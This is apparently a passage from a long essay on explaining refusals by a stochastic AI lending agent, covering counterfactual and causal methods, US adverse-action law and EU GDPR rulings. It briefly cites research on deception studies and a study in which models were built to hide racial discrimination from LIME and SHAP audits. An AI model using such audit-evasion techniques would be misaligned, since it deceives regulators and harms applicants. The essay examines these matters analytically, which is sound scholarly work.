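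Researchers have no ground truth for why a model acted as it did, so *Model Incrimination* (2026), the research paper on these investigations, relies on agreement between independent experiments. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this caution in *Position*, arguing that studies of deception and similar behavior often read too much into what models do, partly because the studies include too few causal tests.

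### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

An applicant may care less about what caused the refusal than about what would get them approved. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in their 2018 article *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000, and that it would have offered him one at £45,000. A computer finds such an explanation by searching for the smallest change to his data that would reverse the decision, and the bank does not have to reveal how its model works. The EU's highest court has since suggested a similar kind of explanation.

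The method assumes a fixed decision rule, so that each file has one result and a boundary separates approval from denial. The lender's agent has no such boundary. It approves the applicant's real file in 70 of 100 runs, so the smallest change that could lead to approval is no change.

One could instead look for the smallest change that brings the refusal rate below some limit, such as 10 percent. Steady deposits would qualify, since the agent refused in only 5 of 100 runs when her file showed them. But somebody has to choose the limit, and a change can seem to work by chance. With 100 runs per version, a change that has no effect will produce 20 refusals or fewer about 1.6 percent of the time. A lender that tried 50 useless changes would have a better than even chance of finding at least one that seemed to cut the rate by a third. The lender should repeat the test on fresh runs before advising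 her.

Good advice may also fail to identify the cause of a decision. The agent might refuse her less often if she had a guarantor, but that does not mean it refused her for lacking one. She could probably also reduce her risk of refusal by moving house, but it would be unacceptable for a lender to recommend that.

Judson and colleagues distinguish between what an agent might have done and what it would necessarily have done. Neither is very informative for a stochastic agent, so a useful answer has to be a probability. The lender's agent might have approved her with either postcode, and it would not necessarily have approved her with the other one, because it still refuses in 12 runs out of 100.

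### From two rates to one refusal

The probability of necessity is the probability that the applicant would not have been refused with the other postcode, given that her run ended in refusal. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out how much one can learn about this probability from refusal rates.

Imagine 100 sets of random draws, each of which settles everything that is left to chance in a run. With her real postcode, 30 of these sets lead to refusal. With the other postcode, 12 do. The lender knows these totals but not how many sets lead to refusal with both postcodes. Call that number *a*:

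| | Refusal with the other postcode | Approval with the other postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with her postcode | *a* | 30 − *a* | 30 |
| Approval with her postcode | 12 − *a* | 58 + *a* | 70 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Her draws were among the 30 in the top row. The other postcode would have prevented the refusal in 30 − *a* of those, so the probability of necessity is (30 − *a*)/30. Since only 12 sets lead to refusal with the other postcode, *a* is at most 12, and the probability is at least 18/30, or 0.60. If *a* is 0, the probability is 1. The two rates are consistent with any value in between.

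In general, if the agent refuses the real file at a rate *r* and the changed file at a rate *s*, then:

max(0, (*r* − *s*)/*r*) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *s*)/*r*)

For her employment history, with rates of 0.30 and 0.24, the range is 0.20 to 1. For her irregular deposits, with rates of 0.30 and 0.05, it is 0.83 to 1. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because a refusal can depend on several things at once. Here, at least 43 percent of the refusals must have depended on both her deposits and her postcode.

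The bounds depend on four assumptions. The lender must choose which version of the file to run without regard to the random draws, which is easy to ensure in a test but not in past records. The postcode must be the only difference between the versions. The applicant's run must come from the same model, settings and surrounding data as the test runs. Finally, there has to be a fact about what each set of draws would have produced with the other postcode, an assumption that raises problems discussed later.

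The formula also treats the rates as exact. With 100 runs of each version, sampling error alone means the lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.78 for the postcode, and from 0 to about 0.49 for employment. If the lender ran each version 1,000 times and found the same rates, the lower bound for the postcode would be between about 0.51 and 0.67, and the upper bound would still be 1. The lender could then say that the postcode had probably been necessary for her refusal.

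Sometimes the rates alone support a firm conclusion. When the legal review contained nothing alarming, Kimi K2.5 never warned the investors. If its true rate in that version is zero, every warning depended on the alarming material, and the probability of necessity is exactly 1. For the ethical content alone, the rates of 65 and 35 percent give a range of 0.46 to 1, so an investigator could not tell from them whether a particular warning would have disappeared without that content.

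A further assumption, monotonicity, always reduces the range to its lower bound. In the lending case, it means that the other postcode doesn't turn an approval into a refusal for any set of draws. The 12 − *a* in the table must then be 0, so *a* is 12 and the probability of necessity is exactly 0.60. This probability is 0.20 for employment and 0.83 for the deposits.

Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for a conventional credit score, where a better value in one field can only help. It is less convincing for an agent that writes hundreds of words before deciding. A new postcode slightly changes the probability of each of those words, and in some runs that may start a line of reasoning that ends in refusal. The lender could show that monotonicity was false if the other postcode produced more refusals overall. Fewer refusals would not show that it was true, because some approvals might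 still have become refusals while more refusals became approvals.

### Holding the random draws fixed

Another way to get a single answer is to model the random draws and keep them the same when the postcode changes. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea, and considers how the answer would have continued if the model had chosen purple. If one edits the word and lets the model continue with new draws, it may go on to something unrelated, such as asking for the user's favorite color. With the original draws, the model keeps the form of its answer and calls purple the color of lavender.

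Reusing the seed is not enough, because the edited text may have a different number of tokens, so the random numbers no longer line up. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step. They then choose tokens with the Gumbel-max method, which gives each possible token *t* its own random number *g*(*t*), drawn from a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest value of:

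log *p*(*t*) + *g*(*t*)

This selects each token *t* with probability *p*(*t*). A counterfactual uses the same random numbers with different probabilities.

In the applicant's run, the agent wrote "irregular", which had a probability of 40 percent, instead of "growing", which had 60. Suppose the random numbers were 1.2 for "irregular" and 0.1 for "growing". The totals are then 0.28 and −0.41, so the agent writes "irregular", which has the higher total. With the other postcode, the probability of "irregular" might be 13 percent, which would be low enough to account for the fall to 12 refusals. The same random numbers now give −0.84 for "irregular" and −0.04 for "growing", so the agent would have written "growing". Continuing in this way, token by token, until the agent reached a decision would give a definite answer about her run.

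The Gumbel-max method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that the agent keeps the token it originally drew unless another token has gained in probability relative to it. If the new postcode had raised "irregular" to 45 percent, the agent would have written it again whatever the random numbers were. With only two options, as here, the method never switches from "growing" to "irregular" when "irregular" becomes less likely, so for a single draw it is equivalent to assuming monotonicity.

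But other methods fit the same probabilities and can give different answers, as in Mahale's simulations. A much simpler agent might draw one number between 0 and 1 and refuse the applicant if it is below 0.30. With the other postcode, one version of this agent refuses below 0.12, and another refuses above 0.88. Both versions refuse in 30 percent of runs on the real file and 12 percent on the changed one. If the applicant's number was 0.05, the first version would still have refused her with the other postcode, and the second would have approved her. Across all refusals, the probability of necessity is 0.60 for the first version and 1 for the second.

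More runs would not help, because they only measure the rates more precisely, and the two versions have the same rates. Chatzi and colleagues make the same point about language models in general.

A lender that runs its own agent could read the code to find out which method the agent uses, store the random numbers, and rerun the applicant's case with the other postcode. But if a programmer replaced that method with another that has the same probabilities, the answer might change, even though the agent would treat every group of applicants exactly as before. It is hard to see why her complaint about her postcode should depend on the choice of method.

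Most lenders would not have the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer them from the text the model wrote. Many sets of numbers could have produced the same text, so the result is usually a range of possible alternatives. The inference also assumes the Gumbel-max method.

Keeping the draws fixed can also wrongly preserve the token an agent chose instead of the meaning of that choice. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent in a game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 means facing the animal. A method that works on tokens always favors the token already drawn, so it makes option 2 more likely and makes a cautious agent look reckless. The lender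 would have the same problem if its agent answered with a number and the test changed the order of the options.

Pona and colleagues instead keep the meaning of the choice as constant as possible. They classify the original action, for example as cautious, and then make cautious actions more likely in the new situation. In their tests, the resulting alternatives were closer in meaning to the original action than those from the token method. This similarity makes the alternatives easier to interpret, but it isn't evidence that the agent would have acted that way. Somebody also still has to choose the categories.

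They also prove that their counterfactuals, averaged over all possible draws, give the same rates as ordinary runs in the new situation. The Gumbel-max method also reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities, so a lender could not use test runs to choose between the two methods. If the lender tells the applicant that the other postcode would have saved her with probability 0.60, it should add that this figure assumes monotonicity, and that without it the test results are consistent with any probability from 0.60 to 1.

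## What United States law requires of a stated reason

The lender could not lawfully have refused the applicant without giving its reasons. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, has given people whom a creditor turns down the right to a written statement of specific reasons, called an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary on it.

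The lender gave "short employment history" as the reason in her notice, although its own tests produced better evidence that her postcode influenced the decision. Whether the law allows this depends on what legally counts as a reason.

### Specific, principal and accurate

Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening an existing borrower's terms and declining to raise a credit limit. A creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can give its reasons with that notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the creditor has 30 days to answer.

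Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes, a creditor's statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the ...". A creditor does not satisfy this standard by writing that the applicant did not meet its internal policies or reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the creditor. A creditor that uses a sample form may not tick the closest box if it did not use the factor listed there. The lender also could not lawfully send the applicant a reason that its agent made up afterwards, however well it fit her file, unless that reason also described the original decision.

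The creditor has to disclose only the principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B sets no number, but the CFPB's commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". If the applicant's postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, the creditor had to disclose it.

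A lawful notice can still give very little detail. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's example learns much more, because the bank tells him what income would have been enough.

The CFPB draws the purposes of the notice from court decisions and a 1976 Senate report. Creditors who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct wrong information the creditor relied on. Congress also expected the notices to help competition. A wrong reason defeats most of these purposes, even when nobody meant to deceive. The applicant might stay in her job for another two years, apply again, and have the agent refuse her because of her deposits.

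### How a creditor selects the reasons

In a traditional scoring system, each factor earns the applicant points, and the creditor approves her if the total reaches a pass mark. An applicant who fails has usually lost points on several factors, so the creditor needs a way to pick the principal ones.

The commentary contains two methods. The creditor can compare her points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose that the lender used a scorecard with a pass mark of 150:

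| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 12 | 30 | 34 |
| Regularity of deposits | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| Debt | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 117 | 155 | 179 |

Her largest shortfall is in employment (18 points) when she is compared with the applicants who barely passed, and in deposits (25 points) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that named two reasons would name the same two under both methods, but a lender that named only one would give her a different reason depending on the method. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results.

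Neither method identifies what would have got her approved. If she raised both her employment and her deposits to the average of the applicants who barely passed, she would have 147 points and the lender would still refuse her.

The commentary has a separate rule for judgmental systems, such as a loan officer reading a file, under which the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". There is no formula for selecting the reasons, so the creditor depends on the officer to report honestly what mattered. Regulation B defines a judgmental system as any system other than a statistically sound scoring system, so the lender's agent would probably count as one, although the commentary's rule refers to a person.

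Some creditors combine a score with an officer's judgment. If the applicant fails on her score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score also used those factors. If her score falls in a gray band and an officer reviews her application and refuses her, the reasons must come from both. A creditor that automatically refuses applicants because of one fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact. So a lender that used an agent to review applicants after a conventional score would have to record the stage at which each applicant failed.

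### The separate explanation of a credit score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice, which applicants can easily mistake for the creditor's reasons. Anyone who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report must give this notice, including employers, landlords and insurers. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the "key factors" that lowered it. The notice can generally list at most four factors, in order of importance, with a fifth allowed if the number of inquiries about the person is a key factor.

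Key factors explain the score, not the decision. The lender's agent might fetch a report with a score of 640, which the credit bureau attributed mainly to high card balances, and then refuse the applicant because of her deposits. The lender should then tell her about the balances under FCRA and about the deposits under ECOA. The commentary states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. A landlord who turned her away after reading the same report would have to give her the score and its key factors, but FCRA would not require him to explain his decision.

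### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that creditors must give reasons for a refusal regardless of the technology they use, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defense. On this reading, a creditor may not use a model for credit decisions if it can't give accurate reasons for the refusals. A footnote adds that creditors who use after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

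The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons for denying or limiting credit. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, the creditor probably can't give the reason as "insufficient projected income". If a creditor cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably not enough, and the creditor may have to name the type of shop. In a 2008 complaint that the CFPB cites, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited people's credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

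The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) omits the later circular from a list of withdrawn guidance on ECOA, but the CFPB's notice lists it, and the CFPB's page for it now contains only "Content has been archived".

The CFPB gave general reasons for the withdrawal and did not dispute what either circular had concluded about adverse-action notices. It wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think companies' reliance on the old guidance was a reason to keep it. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it did not intend to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the guidance in the meantime.

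As NCLC points out, the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change. NCLC advocates for consumers, but this point is hard to dispute. The circulars were never binding, and their main argument consists of quotations from binding rules, so creditors still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's application of those rules to new cases, such as the profession example and the footnote on validation, has lost its official backing, though a court could still find that reasoning persuasive. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can also enforce the law, and an applicant can sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

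Regulation B changed in 2026, but not on this point. In a rule issued on April 22, the CFPB removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that harms a protected group without a legitimate business justification, even if nobody intended the harm (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The amended text in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* still has its section on notifications. Two organizations sued over the rule in October, but none of the three changes they are contesting, which Rouzer (2026) lists in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback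 of Fair Lending Protections*, concerns notices.

The rule does affect what an applicant can do with an honest notice. Suppose the lender admits that the applicant's postcode was a principal reason, and most people in that postcode are Black. Before July, she could have relied on Regulation B to argue that the effect was unlawful whatever the lender intended. Unless the lawsuit succeeds, she will probably have to show that the lender meant to discriminate.

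Banks have little official guidance on how to check an agent's reasons. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly, according to a sentence quoted in American Banker. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage such systems under their general duties, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on the subject.

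### Reasons from machine-learning models

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the model does not assign separate points to each factor. Lenders therefore often select reasons with Shapley values, the method that Shah uses to divide responsibility among the steps of a run. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized a version for predictions, called SHAP.

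The method starts from the prediction for a reference group and replaces the group's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time. Suppose a model puts the default risk of an average applicant at 10 percent and hers at 24. With her deposits and everything else average, the risk is 14 percent. With her employment and everything else average, it is 12 percent. With both, it is 24 percent. Her deposits therefore add 4 points if the lender puts them in first and 12 if it puts them in second, and the average of the two is 8. Her employment adds 2 or 10, for an average of 6. The two values sum to 14, which is the whole gap between her and the average applicant. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is:

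φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference group's.

The lender would list her deposits first. But as with the scorecard, the order can depend on the reference group. If the lender used applicants who were barely approved, the four predictions might be 13 percent with none of her values, 14 with her deposits, 20 with her employment and 24 with both. Her deposits would then get 2.5 points and her employment 8.5. Both calculations are correct, and Regulation B doesn't specify which reference group to use. A lender could cite the commentary, which allows methods that produce substantially similar results, but a model without separate points has no traditional result to compare them with.

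Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues raise a deeper problem in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The calculation needs values for the features that the lender has not yet put in. If it draws them independently, it creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in one job, and the model's predictions for them may be meaningless. If it draws only values realistic given the other features, a feature the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. A lender that put such a feature in a notice would be naming a factor it had never considered or scored.

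Lenders could also abuse these tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by a trait such as race on realistic data but did not discriminate on the artificial data that the tools generate. The tools often attributed the models' decisions to a harmless feature. The experiment required deliberate deception, so it is stronger evidence against relying on these tools in an audit than against trusting the average lender's notices.

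In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object to short lists of reasons in general. They argue that such lists give the lender a lot of discretion over what to reveal, and that the applicant may be unable to change one factor without changing others. For example, an applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also shortens her length of employment.

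These criticisms concern models that give the same file the same score every time, which the lender's agent does not.

### Why government agencies must stand by their reasons

ECOA regulates what a creditor tells the applicant. Federal agencies must also defend their decisions in court using the reasons they gave when they acted.

*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) established that when Congress has given a decision to an agency, a court may uphold it only on the grounds the agency used when making it. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was supervising a utility company's reorganization, the company's managers bought preferred shares. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not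 support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also argued from its experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it at the time. A court that supplied a better reason would in effect be making the Commission's decision itself.

The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result against the managers on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court said that an agency whose reasons are inadequate can explain more fully the reasons it had at the time, or make a new decision for new reasons, but can't use new reasons to defend the old decision.

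*Chenery* does not help when an agency gives a false reason at the time it acts. The Supreme Court faced that problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

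The Court accepted that a census may ask about citizenship and that the evidence could support the Secretary's choice. But it sent the decision back, five to four, because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them, and that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

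The decision is narrow. Officials may have unstated motives alongside a genuine stated one, and courts normally look into an official's thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. The challengers had unusually good evidence. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

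Suppose a federal agency, rather than a private lender, had used the AI agent to refuse the applicant. If the agency had told her the reason was "short employment history" and its lawyers later defended the refusal by citing her deposits, *Chenery* would be an obstacle to that defense. The census case would be harder to apply. As in that case, the stated reason might not match the record of how the decision was made, but nobody would have tried to mislead her. The Court did not have to decide whether such a mismatch is enough on its own to set aside the decision.

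### What private firms need not explain

Both decisions concern judicial review of federal agencies. State agencies answer mainly to their own states' laws, and neither decision binds a private lender. If the applicant sued for discrimination, the lender could defend the refusal with a reason it had left out of its letter.

A lender that defended itself with a reason it hadn't given the applicant would be taking a risk, since the omission might itself violate ECOA. A jury might also distrust the change of story. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age-discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that jurors may infer discrimination from the falsity of an employer's explanation. They don't have to, whereas a court must reject an agency's late reason even if everybody believes it. Proving that a lender's reason was false also doesn't automatically get the applicant her loan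 or a new decision, and she may receive only damages.

Outside of credit decisions, American law often doesn't require a stated reason. An employer can generally reject a job applicant without explanation, as long as its actual reason is lawful. If the employer relied on a background report, FCRA requires it to tell the applicant so and gives the applicant a chance to dispute the report, but doesn't require the employer to explain the rejection. None of these rules requires an AI company to explain why its model declined a user's request.

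Colorado will require more of private firms from January 1, 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, hiring, housing, insurance and health care. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the firm must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask which system and version the firm used and what categories of data the system received, correct inaccurate data, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A creditor can use its ECOA notice as the disclosure if the notice also meets the state's requirements. The state has since adopted detailed rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

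Unlike ECOA, the act does not expressly require the firm to tell the person the principal reasons for the decision. It does require that the human reviewer have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, and not simply default to that output. A reviewer could therefore know which factors counted against a rejected job applicant without the applicant having a right to learn them. The applicant could not sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

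## The right to an explanation in European law

Lenders in the European Union (EU) must follow different rules from American ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. It restricts important decisions that companies make about people entirely by machine, and entitles those people to information about the logic involved. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that information had to include an explanation of the person's own case. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, recognized a right to an explanation in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. The EU's AI Act contains another such right, but that right may help few people before December 2027.

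### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The lender's agent enters "refused" in the lender's system without any employee taking part, so Article 22 would apply.

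The provisions on information and explanation are spread over several places, which the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out:

| Provision | When it applies | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | When it collects data from the person | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and their significance and likely consequences |
| Article 14 | When it gets the data from someone else | The same information |
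| Article 15 | When the person asks | The same information, and a copy of the person's data |
| Article 22(3) | When it relies on a contract or on consent | Human intervention, and a chance for the person to give their view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | After an automated decision | The same safeguards, and "an explanation of the decision reached" |

Only the recital mentions an explanation. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles that follow, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

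The GDPR covers far more kinds of decision than ECOA, including hiring, insurance and phone contracts. But these provisions would not entitle the applicant to an explanation if a loan officer had read her file and refused her, whereas ECOA requires reasons whether a person or a machine decides. Even after an automated refusal, she would have to ask for the information under Article 15, and the company would normally have a month to reply.

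### Explaining the system or explaining the decision

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that one could tell which features mattered most, or whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority.

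Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. On their reading, the lender would have to tell the applicant that its agent considers income, employment, debts and payment history, and what a refusal would mean for her. The lender would not have to tell her which of those factors counted against her.

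Their case rests on the wording and the drafting history. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation into the article on automated decisions, but the final version has it only in the recital, which suggests that lawmakers left it out of the binding text on purpose. Articles 13 and 14 require information when a company obtains the data, usually before it has made any decision to explain. Article 15 also applies afterwards, but it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they thought it should have the same general meaning. They still recommended that lawmakers add a right to an explanation of individual decisions.

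Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that "meaningful" has to mean meaningful to the person who receives the information, who usually has no technical training. The information must at least enable her to use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Their argument seems stronger than the one from drafting history, because an applicant who knows only that the agent considers employment and debts can hardly contest a refusal when she doesn't know what to dispute.

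They also doubted that one can neatly separate the system from the decision. If a scoring formula always gives the same file the same score, anyone who knows the formula and the applicant's data can work out her result, so a thorough explanation of the system would also explain the decision about her. This does not hold for the lender's agent, because a perfect description of the agent, together with her complete file, implies only a 30 percent chance of refusal.

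In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale question whether a right to an explanation would do much good. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people can protect themselves once they have information. Most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, and one person's explanation rarely exposes unfair treatment of a group. Edwards and Veale think explanations built around a person's own case are more promising than descriptions of a whole model. But they put more hope in other parts of the GDPR that do not depend on each person making a complaint, such as the duty to assess risky processing in advance and the provisions on certification.

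### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy a credit score from another company and make the final decision themselves. If only that final step counted as the decision, the scoring company could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

A lender refused a loan to OQ, a woman in Germany, after receiving a negative score for her from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

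On December 7, 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, the CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. It reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's choice counted as a decision, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency would not have to.

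A credit agency can therefore owe people an explanation even though it never refuses anyone a loan. Under the ruling, a score would not count as a decision if the lender used it as one minor factor among many.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could also affect a lender that has an employee approve its agent's recommendations. Suppose the agent recommends refusing an applicant, and the employee follows such recommendations 98 percent of the time after a glance at the file. The recommendation could then already be the decision. The lender could object that the Court was closing a gap between two companies, whereas here one company runs the agent and makes the decision. But European data protection authorities had already advised that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, so the lender would probably have to show that the employee really considers each case.

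### The refused €10 phone contract

CK, a woman in Austria, wanted to sign or extend a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found, through an automated assessment, that she could not be relied on to pay. Yet the agency had given her a good score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

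She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had predicted her behavior.

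The ruling was final, but the agency gave her nothing further. When she asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the agency comply, the city replied that it already had. She went to court again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to disclose. According to the CJEU, the expert's minimum consisted of:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
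- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss center for banking law, explains that these would be other people's scores. CK could then have checked whether the agency's account was true. If people with data much like hers had received very different scores, the agency must have left something out.

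The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. In its judgment of February 27, 2025, the Court treated "meaningful information about the logic involved" as a right to an explanation. It relied partly on what is essentially Selbst and Powles's argument, that the purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision.

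The company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, refers to using her data "with a view to obtaining a specific result, such as a credit profile".

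The word "actually" matters because the agency had described its method to CK, but the description did not seem to fit what had happened to her. A company that gives a general account of its scoring but applied something else in the case at hand has not complied, even if the account is clear and plausible. American law has a similar requirement for a creditor's stated reasons.

According to the press release, providing an algorithm alone is not "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". CDBF reports that the Court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason, and that it expects companies to find simple ways to convey the rationale of a decision or the criteria behind it. In *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the German data protection lawyer Helbing summarizes the standard as an explanation specific to the individual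 case, which lets the person check that the data are accurate and that the company processed them lawfully.

Of the items on the expert's list, CK's data is clearly relevant, but the formula is neither sufficient for an explanation nor always necessary to satisfy the Court.

According to the press release, the Court also suggested that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Suppose a lender used the scorecard described earlier, on which the applicant received 117 points and needed 150. If five years in her job would have earned her 18 more points and steady deposits another 15, the lender could tell her that neither change alone would have been enough, but both together would have got her approved. She would learn more from this than from the complete table of points.

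Accounts of this part of the judgment differ. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* treats it as something the company must explain, but the press release describes it only as an option. CDBF calls it a good method and connects it with the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2018. Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped develop the kind of explanation the Court later recommended, though they had argued that the GDPR did not require explanations of individual decisions.

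A European lender has to explain how it used an applicant's data, whereas an American lender need not say how a factor counted against her. But the Court did not require companies to identify the principal reasons for a decision, as ECOA does. A European lender could perhaps explain clearly how it used ten pieces of data without telling the applicant that two of them had determined the decision.

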